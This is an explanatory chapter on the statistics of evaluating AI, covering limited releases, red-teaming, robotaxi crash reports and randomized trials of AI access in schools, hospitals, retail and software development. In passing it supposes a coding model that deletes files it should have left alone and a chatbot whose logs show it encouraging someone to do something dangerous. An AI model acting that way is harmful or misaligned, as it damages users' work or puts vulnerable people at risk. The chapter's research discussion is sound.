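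Developers can have good reasons for these programs other than measuring safety, such as giving defenders time to fix software before attackers have the same tools. But a developer may be tempted to cite an uneventful trial as evidence that a wider release would be safe. How strongly the trial supports that conclusion depends on the kind of harm.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 5,000 employees of vetted organizations and finds no attempt to misuse it in three months. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The trial would therefore offer little reassurance about a release to 10 million people, even if they were just like the testers, because as many as 6,000 of them might try to misuse the model.

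The testers differ from the public because the developer chose people it trusted. Suppose one in 2,000 members of the public would try to misuse the model, but only one in 100,000 vetted employees would. The trial would then have about a 95% chance of finding no misuse, while the public release would lead to roughly 5,000 attempts. Running the trial for longer or with a thousand times as many vetted employees would not help much, because it would still measure the misuse rate among vetted employees rather than the public.

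The employees also don't behave independently. If they all work for 12 organizations with similar rules, the trial resembles a test of 12 users more than one of 5,000. The developer can count only the misuse it detects, and it may have no way to detect misuse by customers whose data it has promised not to keep.

A limited release is much better at revealing harms that don't depend on bad intentions. If a coding model sometimes deletes files it should have left alone, it will probably do so for both bank employees and hobbyists, and a careful organization is more likely to notice and report it. Vetted users can also find out whether safeguards block legitimate work. The results may still understate the risk to the public, because experienced staff check the model's output and usually keep backups. The results also can't show how the model affects children, or lonely people who talk to a chatbot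 for hours a day.

Developers also hire red-teamers, testers who deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. Selecting these testers raises the observed failure rate, because nearly all of them are trying to cause failures. If they succeed in 5% of their attempts, that doesn't mean 5% of ordinary conversations will go wrong. Red-teaming shows what a determined person can do with the model, which a trial among trusted users can't. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since millions of people may later try methods that a few dozen testers didn't think of.

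Staged public releases avoid the bias that comes from vetting users, because anyone can use each version. But the early versions are weaker, so people with the most harmful plans may find them useless. A small model's good safety record is therefore weak evidence that a much more capable model is safe.

### Incident reports and news stories

Accident reports can make AI look more dangerous than it is, because they leave out the trips and conversations in which nothing went wrong and those in which the system prevented harm.

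In February 2026, another Fortune (2026) article reported that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in about 800,000 miles in Austin, Texas. By Tesla's figures, human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so they would have had about four over that distance. The article attributes another estimate to the road-safety agency, that Americans crash once every 500,000 miles. By that estimate, the robotaxis crashed eight times as often as humans.

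But the robotaxi and human figures count different things. Companies that operate driverless cars have to report any contact that causes any damage. The agency estimates that people don't report 60% of crashes that damage only property. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles and objects, no vehicle's speed changed by more than one mile per hour. Tesla's definition of a minor collision requires a change of about five miles per hour, so many of the robotaxis' 14 crashes might not qualify.

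The figure of one crash per 500,000 miles also seems to count crashes, whereas the robotaxi figure counts vehicles that crashed. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the national rates as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the vehicle rate, to match the robotaxi count, raises the expected number for human drivers over 800,000 miles from 1.6 to about 2.6. The gap then falls from eightfold to about fivefold, before any allowance for minor bumps or for the difference between Austin's streets and the rest of the country.

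Tesla's robotaxis may still be worse than human drivers. If 41% of their crashes were as light as Waymo's lightest, excluding those would leave eight, about twice as many as expected from the minor-collision figure. Outsiders can't check that share because, according to the senators' letter, Tesla is the only company that routinely asks the agency to hide the details of its crash reports.

The agency doesn't collect the mileage data needed to turn these reports into rates. The letter quotes the agency's statement that the reports have not been "normalized or adjusted by any measure of exposure". Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. If a company doesn't, a rise in its reports could mean that its cars are becoming more dangerous or that it has more of them on the road.

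News stories about chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and one person in 1,000 has a psychiatric emergency each year. About 100,000 users would have an emergency that year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have talked to it in the days before, so reporters could find hundreds of troubling cases that it did not cause. If it had prevented 10,000 other emergencies, those would produce no news stories. But a single case can be important if the logs show the chatbot encouraging someone to do something dangerous, because the developer can then fix that behaviour without knowing how common it is.

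## Giving out AI access at random

A company with 500 AI licences and 1,000 employees who want one is like an oversubscribed charter school. If it assigns the licences by lottery, the 500 employees who miss out show what would have happened to the winners without a licence. The company can follow all 1,000 people in its own records, including winners who never open the tool. It can then estimate the same two effects as the charter studies, the intention-to-treat effect of offering access and the complier effect on people who use the tool because of the offer.

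An organization with enough licences for everyone can also choose at random who gets an invitation, who goes first or which teams take part.

| What chance decides | What the trial estimates | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a licence | Effect of access, compared with whatever people use otherwise | The others use a free chatbot or get help from colleagues with licences |
| Who gets an invitation or training for a tool that is open to all | Effect of the invitation, and of the tool on those it persuades | Few people respond, or the invitation changes behaviour by itself |
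| Who gets the tool first | Effect of having the tool while the others wait | The wait is too short, or people postpone work until their turn |
| Which teams or offices get it | Effect on a whole team, including the help members give each other | There are too few teams, or people move between them |

Suppose an AI assistant raises the output of people with a licence by 10%, and their colleagues without one gain 4% by asking them for help. A trial that randomizes individuals would report an effect of about 6%. If the company randomizes whole offices instead, people without licences have nobody to ask, and the trial reports 10%. But people in the same office share a manager and a workload, so their results tend to be alike, and each extra person from the same office adds less information:

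effective number of people = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of people in each office, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between offices. With 1,000 people in 40 offices of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the trial is about as precise as one that randomizes 294 individuals.

### The tools people already have

In most universities and offices, people who lose a lottery for AI licences can use a free chatbot instead. The lottery is still fair, but the study then compares the licence with a free chatbot rather than with no AI, and winners may not use AI much more than losers.

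Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, avoided this problem by controlling what students could use. Their trial took place at Middlebury College in the United States, where more than 80% of students already used AI. The 211 undergraduates in the trial had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. In each of eight time slots, the researchers randomly assigned students to one of two computer labs and randomly chose which lab could use AI. Two proctors in each lab watched for forbidden use.

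Access raised AI use by 61 percentage points in the students' own reports and by 66 points in the logs of the ChatGPT accounts provided. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been given access scored 0.28 SD higher, and the estimated effect of using AI was 0.41 SD. A week later, the students given access were still 0.21 SD ahead, but chance could more easily explain this smaller gap.

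Suppose the college had given accounts to a random half of its students without restricting AI use by the rest, and 95% of the winners and 80% of the losers had used AI. An effect of 0.41 SD on users would then have produced a gap of only 0.15 × 0.41 = 0.06 SD between winners and losers, and the researchers would have needed about 20 times as many students to detect it. The drawback of their strict control is that the trial covers only 35 supervised minutes. Over a whole term, students could also use AI to finish their homework sooner and study less.

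Access also seems to have led students in the AI labs to break the rules of the first test more often, by about 6 percentage points according to the proctors and 10 according to the students themselves. Contractor and Reyes calculate that the rule-breaking accounts for roughly a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

Students were given access to AI at random, but they chose how to use it. About 61% of the AI users worked with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work for them and 27% did both. Those who had it do the work submitted better essays on the day, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write alone. This comparison is between self-selected groups, and students less interested in the topic may have been more likely to hand over the writing.

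The size of an effect also depends on what the control group gets. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven randomized experiments at an online retailer. The largest gain in sales, 16.3%, came from a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought anything. The control group received an automatic message that no customer service was available.

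In further experiments, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Combining the two raised sales by 25% compared with no service and by a less certain 11.5% compared with human agents alone. A shop that already has people answering customers should therefore not expect the chatbot to raise sales by 16.3%. The retailer's managers had also chosen the seven uses of AI they considered most promising. Later uses might do worse, as Opower's later sites did.

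### From offer to use in a hospital

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial that began in June 2025 at a large public hospital in China's Sichuan Province. The researchers randomly chose which patients booking an appointment online received a link to a medical chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it before their visit. They also randomly chose 62 of the 179 physicians and sent no links to those physicians' patients.

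Patients received a link for 5,828 visits. The share of all these visits that ended with a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower than among the same physicians' other patients. On average, 87% of visits ended with a prescription.

Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Patients without a link couldn't use it at all, so the difference in take-up is also 17.1 points. The complier effect on prescriptions is therefore −4.6 ÷ 0.171 = −27 points. The other outcomes scale up in the same way (all figures are in percentage points):

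| Outcome of the visit | Effect of offering the chatbot | Effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Prescription for traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Prescription for antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Another visit within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

A hospital that plans to send every patient the same link should use the first column, provided its patients respond as these did. The second column describes the people who opened the chatbot. They were more likely than other patients with a link to be young, male, employed and visiting for the first time. Patients were about 45 on average, and 44% were farmers.

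The trial contains no information about what the chatbot would have done for the other 83%. If the hospital made it a compulsory part of booking, the average effect on prescriptions would be:

0.171 × (−27) + 0.829 × (effect on patients who ignored the link)

The average is −4.6 points if the chatbot would have had no effect on those patients, and −27 points if it would have affected them as much as it affected the users. Older patients might find the chatbot hard to use and ignore its advice, or they might have more prescriptions to question.

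Low take-up also makes a trial less precise. The effect of the offer shrinks in proportion to take-up, so the sample needed to detect it is proportional to the inverse square of take-up. At 17.1% take-up, the trial needed about 34 times as many visits as it would have if everyone had used the chatbot.

As in the charter lotteries, the division is valid only if the offer affects prescriptions solely by getting patients to use the chatbot. If the hospital's message alone had lowered prescriptions by 1 point, perhaps by prompting patients to prepare questions, the effect of using the chatbot would be −3.6 ÷ 0.171 = −21 points. An effect of −27 is surprisingly large given that patients sent only about 1.2 messages per visit on average. But the conversations suggest that the chatbot was responsible. It attached warnings to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics,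 while it recommended tests without a warning 94.5% of the time. Prescriptions fell and tests rose, as one would expect if patients took this advice to their doctors.

Chen and colleagues tested for spillovers using the 62 physicians who had no patients with links. If doctors had learned from patients who used the chatbot, they might have begun to prescribe less to everyone, and the trial would have understated the effect. There was no sign of this, as patients without links received similar treatment from these physicians and from those who also saw patients with links. But patients had used the chatbot before fewer than one in ten online-booked visits to the physicians in the trial, and doctors might change their habits if half their patients arrived with a chatbot's advice.

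The medical records cover every completed visit, but the patient survey had a response rate of only 13%, and patients with a link were less likely to answer. Those who did answer reported lower satisfaction with their visits and less intention to follow the doctor's advice. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on prescriptions, because the patients who answered may differ between the two groups.

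### Partial use

Unlike the hospital chatbot, which patients either opened or didn't, many workplace tools are used for some tasks and not for others. In early 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested an AI assistant on 5,940 customer-service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. It gave the assistant to 2,895 of them at random, while the other 3,045 waited four weeks. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it, and agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that 17.9% of the agents with access never used a suggestion and 6.2% used one in every chat. On an average day, agents used suggestions in about 29% of their chats.

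| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of customers who were dissatisfied | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returned with the same problem within three days | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The last column describes an agent who goes from using suggestions in no chats to using them in all. Few agents did that, so the figures are based on the assumption that the gain grows in proportion to use. If agents used suggestions mainly in the chats where suggestions helped most, using them in every chat would bring smaller gains than the table shows.

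Comparing users with non-users would have made the assistant look worse than it is, because agents with lower customer ratings before the trial used it more. Comparing the agents who got the assistant with themselves a month earlier would have overstated its benefit. Their average rating rose by 0.11, more than twice the 0.042 effect of access estimated in the trial. The two figures are not calculated in quite the same way, but much of the rise probably came from something else, such as new agents getting better at the job.

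Ni and colleagues found no effect of access on agents who never used a suggestion, which supports dividing the effect of access by take-up. The average effect on ratings combines opposite effects on different agents. Ratings improved for agents who had been doing badly, but the best-rated fifth received lower ratings with the assistant, and their customers returned more often with the same problem. Those agents spent longer away from each conversation when they used the assistant, which may have disrupted the way they handled several chats at once.

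In one of the online retail experiments, the company rather than the users limited exposure to AI. It randomly divided 13.7 million customers into a group that got its usual marketing notifications and a group that could get AI-written ones. To limit risk, it sent AI messages to only about 40% of the second group. Over one day, sales were 1.6% higher in the second group than in the first. Only 0.16% of customers bought anything, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

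Fang and colleagues divide 1.6% by 0.40 to get a gain of 4% among customers who saw AI messages. This assumes that the 40% were chosen at random. In money, the gain averages about a tenth of a cent per person who saw a message, however the retailer chose them. But if the retailer had picked customers who usually spend twice the average, a tenth of a cent would be a gain of only 2%. That amount would also be a poor guide to how the other 60% would respond.

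### Access that did little on average

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) randomly divided 640 small business owners in Kenya into two groups. One group got an AI assistant on WhatsApp that used GPT-4 to give business advice. The other got a business training guide, so that any benefit from simply receiving help would appear in both groups. Of the 322 owners with the assistant, 275 (85%) used it at least once, so low take-up can't explain a weak result. Of all 640 owners, 97% completed every follow-up survey.

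Average revenues and profits hardly differed between the groups. One estimate was a gain of 0.05 SD, with a plausible range of −0.06 to 0.16. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained 0.19 SD, about 15%, while the others lost 0.09 SD, about 8%. The loss is more certain than the gain. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says that the stronger businesses "may have benefited by over 15%".

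Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners who had the assistant were more likely than those without it to cut prices or pay for advertising, which may not bring in enough customers to cover the cost. Stronger owners more often made changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts.

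The assistant did not help the weaker owners, yet 88% of them asked it at least one question, compared with 84% of the stronger owners. Neither group seems to have known in advance whether it would gain, so high take-up was not evidence that the assistant was helping.

Sometimes so few people use a tool that a trial can't measure its effect. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave software that predicts a client's likely sentence to American public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer. Hardly any of the defenders used it, even though they had expressed strong interest beforehand and the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did in tests.

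In interviews, lawyers were reluctant to change their routines and doubted that the software would help. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had. From this result, an office that plans only to hand out such software can expect little to change. But the result doesn't show whether using the predictions would lead to shorter sentences. If 5% of lawyers had used the software, the researchers would have needed 400 times as many cases to find out as with full use.

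### How many studies can test cause and effect

Studies of AI still rarely give out access at random. The AI Hub for Education's November 2026 review (Walker, Fesler and colleagues) drew on a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in schooling, of which only 52, about 3%, were strong enough to test cause and effect.

Many of the other papers were never meant to measure an effect, because the collection includes descriptive studies and reviews of earlier research. The newest papers are a better guide. Of 868 published between October 2025 and June 2026, 201 used random assignment or a quasi-experiment, which seeks a fair comparison group without random assignment. Only 32 of those met the reviewers' standard. A language model did the first round of screening and may have rejected some good studies. The collection is also mostly preprints, so it may have missed papers published elsewhere.

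Not all of the 52 papers test access to AI. In one trial, 770 Taiwanese high-school students all used the same AI tutor and were randomly assigned practice problems that either adapted to each student or came in a fixed order. Adaptive ordering raised scores by 0.15 SD, but the trial can't show how either group would have done without the tutor. Some of the other studies are tiny, including one with 22 programmers and one with 24 undergraduates. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether learning gains last long term.

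### Tools that people have yet to learn

Supporters of AI tools can object that short trials end before people have learned to use the tools. An access trial's result is the share of people who use the tool multiplied by the average gain among those who do, and either number could grow over time.

There is good evidence that use grows after people get access, often slowly. Alibaba's agents used the assistant more over the four weeks, mostly by sending more suggestions unedited. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (2026), a review of research on AI adoption, describes a study of 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms, in which only about half had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their firm bought licences. A one-month trial at one of those firms would probably have understated the later effect of access, even if nobody became any better at using the tools.

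Use can also fall, as it did when Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant to one of its own divisions. Use jumped at first, then dropped sharply because employees had no protected time to learn the assistant. Use recovered only after managers changed their approach. A trial that ended before the drop would have overstated how much employees went on to use the assistant.

There is much less evidence that each use becomes more valuable. In the Sichuan hospital, the effects on prescriptions and tests appeared only from the second week, but most patients booked just once or twice, so the delay was probably due to chance or a change among the doctors. Khan Academy's AI tutor in Tennessee was linked to larger gains in its second year, when students also practised more. The Middlebury students benefited within 35 minutes, though most already had experience with chatbots.

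Trials can also overstate AI's benefits by giving people help that most workplaces don't. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* points out that researchers often choose suitable tasks, show participants how to use the tool and prompt them to use it. Ordinary employees may get only a login. Early gains can also come partly from novelty, a possibility Fang and colleagues raise for AI-written marketing.

An organization could test the objection by randomly assigning people to three groups. One would get the tool, one would get the tool with training and time to practise, and one would wait a year for the tool. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the training and practice add, and repeated measurements would show whether the gains grow. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents on the 29th day, so its trial can't show whether the losses among its best agents would have lasted.

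## Who volunteers for AI trials and which tasks they submit

A trial that randomly assigns AI access offers something to people who don't have it yet. By 2025 many software developers were already using AI, so a trial with a comparison group had to ask them to do some of their work without it. The developers who would lose most by working without AI are the least likely to agree. METR ran into this problem when it tried to repeat its first trial, which had found that developers overestimated how much AI sped them up.

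### The first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who maintained large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, that would take up to two hours. After they forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could not use generative AI on the other tasks. Because they had defined the tasks before the toss, they could not make AI look better by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

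The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers estimated AI's effect with this equation:

log(time taken) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

"AI allowed" is 1 or 0, and e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time. AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but they also happened to be somewhat harder. Using the forecast to adjust for difficulty reduces the difference to 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

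The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Such mistakes are a good reason to distrust the time savings users report in surveys.

The trial covered people who knew their code extremely well, working with tools that could do far less than today's. It also provided little evidence about heavy AI users, since only one developer reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor. That developer seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had already had more than 100 hours of experience, and including their tasks brought the estimated speedup for the two of them to roughly zero.

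Becker and colleagues suspected that developers who relied on AI might avoid a study that barred them from using it on half of their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they were unlikely to join another such study for that reason.

### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when more developers had started using agents such as Claude Code, which can write and test code with little supervision. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

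| Developers | Period | Change in time when AI was allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues called these data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. They thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much. The intervals in the table allow only for chance, so they would be just as narrow if the developers who gained most from AI had all declined to take part.

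The first two rows are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because six of the original developers did not return, and those who did may have gained more or less from AI than the others. The first trial's researchers had expected AI to help more in small, new projects, yet the new recruits, whose group included such projects, had the smaller estimated gain. That could be chance, since the intervals overlap, or the developers who would have gained most may have turned METR down.

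### Developers who stay away and tasks they withhold

METR (2026) found that a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even when they were paid and chose the tasks themselves. One of the original developers was "torn" about returning because they wanted to help but really liked using AI.

Developers who joined the trial could still leave out tasks they wanted to use AI for. In a survey, 30% to 50% said they had done this. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand, because it would be painful if the coin toss ruled out AI.

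Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI saves a little time on seven of them and a lot on the other three, so the developer submits only the seven.

| Tasks | Number | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 7 | 14 | 12.6 | 10% |
| Withheld | 3 | 18 | 6 | 67% |
| All | 10 | 32 | 18.6 | 42% |

Each of the seven submitted tasks is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, and the measured saving is 10% of the time. That is correct for those tasks, but AI would save this developer 42% of their time across all ten. The three tasks the developer withheld make up more than half of the hours of work without AI.

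The coin toss can't correct this, because neither the AI-allowed nor the AI-disallowed group contains any of the withheld tasks. The overall saving is an average of two numbers, weighted by hours of work without AI:

overall saving = (share submitted × saving on submitted tasks) + (share withheld × saving on withheld tasks)

The trial measures only the first saving. Including ten times as many tasks would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not bring it any closer to 42%. A larger sample also would not correct for the absence of developers who decline to take part.

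This is selection on gains, but in the opposite direction from the invented study assistant, whose volunteers gained more than other students. Students volunteered to get the assistant, whereas METR's developers had to give up AI on some tasks. Sceptics had no similar reason to stay away, because they didn't have to use AI even on tasks where it was allowed.

The argument assumes that developers can tell where AI helps them most, but in the first trial they badly misjudged its average effect. If they judged individual tasks equally poorly, the tasks they withheld would be much like the ones they submitted, and withholding them would cause little bias. METR judged that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that its study was probably missing the most active users of AI.

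### Lower pay

The cut in pay probably made both kinds of selection worse. Suppose a developer values an extra hour of their time at $100, and the coin toss rules out AI for a task that would take 2 hours with it and 20 without. At $150 an hour, the developer gains $900 from the 18 extra hours. At $50 an hour they lose $900, and they would lose more on a task where AI saves more time, so they would do better to keep such tasks out of the trial.

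METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay, but both changed between the trials, so the data can't separate their effects.

### Unfinished tasks

Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. This attrition can bias the comparison even when tasks are assigned at random, as in the charter-school lotteries. If developers abandon the longest AI-disallowed tasks, the trial will underestimate how useful AI is, even for the tasks in the trial.

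*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) gives a way to calculate how much attrition could have distorted a study's results. It trims the group with fewer missing results until both groups have the same share of results, once by removing the highest results and once by removing the lowest.

Suppose a coin toss splits 20 tasks evenly. Developers finish all ten AI-allowed tasks, in 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 hours. They finish only eight of the ten AI-disallowed tasks, in 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 hours. Lee's method assumes that any task a developer would finish without AI, they would also finish with it. Because of the coin toss, about eight of the AI-allowed tasks are then ones that developers would have finished either way, and about two are ones they would have finished only with AI. In general:

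share to remove = (share finished with AI − share finished without AI) ÷ share finished with AI

Here that is (100% − 80%) ÷ 100% = 20%, or two tasks. Nobody knows which two, so the researchers try both extremes:

| AI-allowed tasks counted | Average with AI | Average without AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3.0 hours | 3.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Without the two slowest | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 1.0 hour |
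| Without the two fastest | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 0 |

On tasks that developers would finish either way, AI saves between zero and one hour. Without Lee's assumption, the data would be consistent with anything from AI adding an average of 0.2 hours per task, if the two abandoned tasks would have taken no time, to AI saving a very large amount of time, if they would have taken a year each.

The width of the range depends on the difference in missing results between the groups, and hardly at all on the total number missing. Lee's example was Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people, which the government evaluated with a randomized trial. Researchers can observe wages only for people who have a job. In the 90th week after random assignment, about 54% of the participants had no wage to measure, yet the bounds on the wage effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. They were this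 close because the two groups were almost equally likely to be employed that week. Without Lee's assumption, the bounds were −75% and +80%.

Attrition had little effect on the result of METR's first trial. Developers failed to finish six AI-allowed tasks (about 4%) and seven AI-disallowed tasks (about 6%). Lee's method would remove two or three of the 136 AI-allowed tasks, which could hardly turn a 19% slowdown into a time saving. Developers who finished all their tasks had a similar slowdown of 21%. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 other tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard. METR reviewed the dropped tasks and concluded that the reasons were unrelated to whether AI was allowed.

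Attrition can be much more serious in other AI experiments. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, was missing so many more results from the treated group than from the control group that its analysts removed 24% of the control group's results on one task and 29% on another to calculate bounds on the effects. On the first task, the estimated effect was −4.96 on the study's scale, with bounds of −7.01 and −3.34, so the treatment lowered scores even in the best case. On the second, the estimate was +0.77, with bounds of −1.58 and +1.90, so the treatment may have helped or harmed.

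Lee's assumption may also fail. A developer might abandon a task because the AI made a mess of it, even though they would have finished it by hand. And the method can't correct for withheld tasks, because they are missing equally from both groups and the share to remove is therefore zero.

### How much the missing tasks could matter

METR released its data, and a blogger who writes as TFD used them to look for differences between tasks and between developers. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 6% across the second trial, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the other tasks.

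This suggests that developers have some idea where AI helps them, so the tasks they withheld probably had larger gains than the ones they submitted. But the evidence is weak. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no uncertainty intervals. Developers could also forecast a saving of an hour only on fairly long tasks, so the difference may reflect task length more than developers' judgment.

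TFD also estimated each developer's gain, using a model that pulls uncertain individual results towards the average. The largest was 25%.

TFD then made a rough guess at the effect of selection by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It assumed that the missing tasks gained seven points more than the submitted ones, the difference between 12% and 5%, which raises the average for the developers in the trial to about 10%. It also assumed that the missing developers all gained as much as the best one in the trial, with the same bonus for missing tasks, which gives them an average of about 28%. Averaging the two groups gives a saving of about 20%.

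TFD chose these values to lean towards large gains and did not present 20% as a best guess. Half is also a high estimate of the share of tasks that are missing, since METR found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld *some* tasks, and those could be a much smaller share of the work. The true figure could still be higher than 20%, because developers said they withheld tasks with very large savings. A task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without has a saving of 90%, far larger than any in TFD's calculation.

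The second trial had measurement problems too. Developers using agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If they counted the waiting time in full, AI would look slower than it was. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions.

### Higher pay, other kinds of randomization and fixed tasks

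METR's experience is probably common. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of how AI access changes human performance. The studies recruited mainly through partner organizations, social media and direct outreach, and the median study had 110 participants. The experts' suggested remedies included a phased rollout, in which everyone eventually gets the tool. This makes volunteering more attractive when a tool is new, but it offers nothing to developers who already have it.

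METR has considered paying more and running shorter, more intensive experiments. Higher pay directly addresses the reason participants withhold tasks like the 20-hour one, but it is expensive. At $150 an hour, that task would cost $3,000 without AI and $300 with it. METR expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

Another option is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each one uses AI for everything or for nothing. Those with AI would have no reason to withhold their best tasks. But developers who face weeks without AI are even more likely to refuse to take part, and those assigned to work without it may quit or pick only easy tasks, which would make the two groups different. The trial would also be less precise, as when a company randomizes whole offices. If 10% of the variation in results came from differences between developers,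 57 people with 14 tasks each would provide about as much information as 350 independent tasks, even though they did about 800.

Researchers can instead give everyone the same task so that developers can't withhold any, but the researchers' own choice of task can then skew the result. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, developers finished 56% faster with AI, but their task was to write a very basic web server, and AI models are trained on a lot of similar code.

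METR tried a version of this design in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

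Nobody in METR's pilot had to work without AI, so heavy users had much less reason to stay away. But this meant the pilot couldn't compare working with AI to working without it. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast, but the pilot didn't measure the 1.5. The pilot also used a single task with a clear measure of success, which may suit AI better than most research does.

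### Asking developers

METR was also optimistic about carefully worded questionnaires, because respondents don't have to give up AI to take part. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

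METR considers value a better measure than speed, because speed also counts tasks that people would otherwise have skipped, as in Anthropic's survey of its staff. METR showed in *Task Substitution and Uplift* that this can make gains on the tasks people used to do, gains on the tasks they do now and gains in value differ substantially.

Selection also affects the survey, probably in the opposite direction from the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so if keen users were also more likely to reply, the medians are too high. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

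Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The first trial measured a slowdown around the same time. The people and projects were different, so one result doesn't refute the other. But the survey doesn't show how much of the gap comes from respondents misremembering and how much from who replied.

### Studying a whole company

METR has also studied AI's effect on research across Anthropic, an approach that doesn't require individuals to work without AI. It spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining data on the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively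 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. There was no version of Anthropic without AI to compare with, so the 80% depends on judgment about what else had changed.

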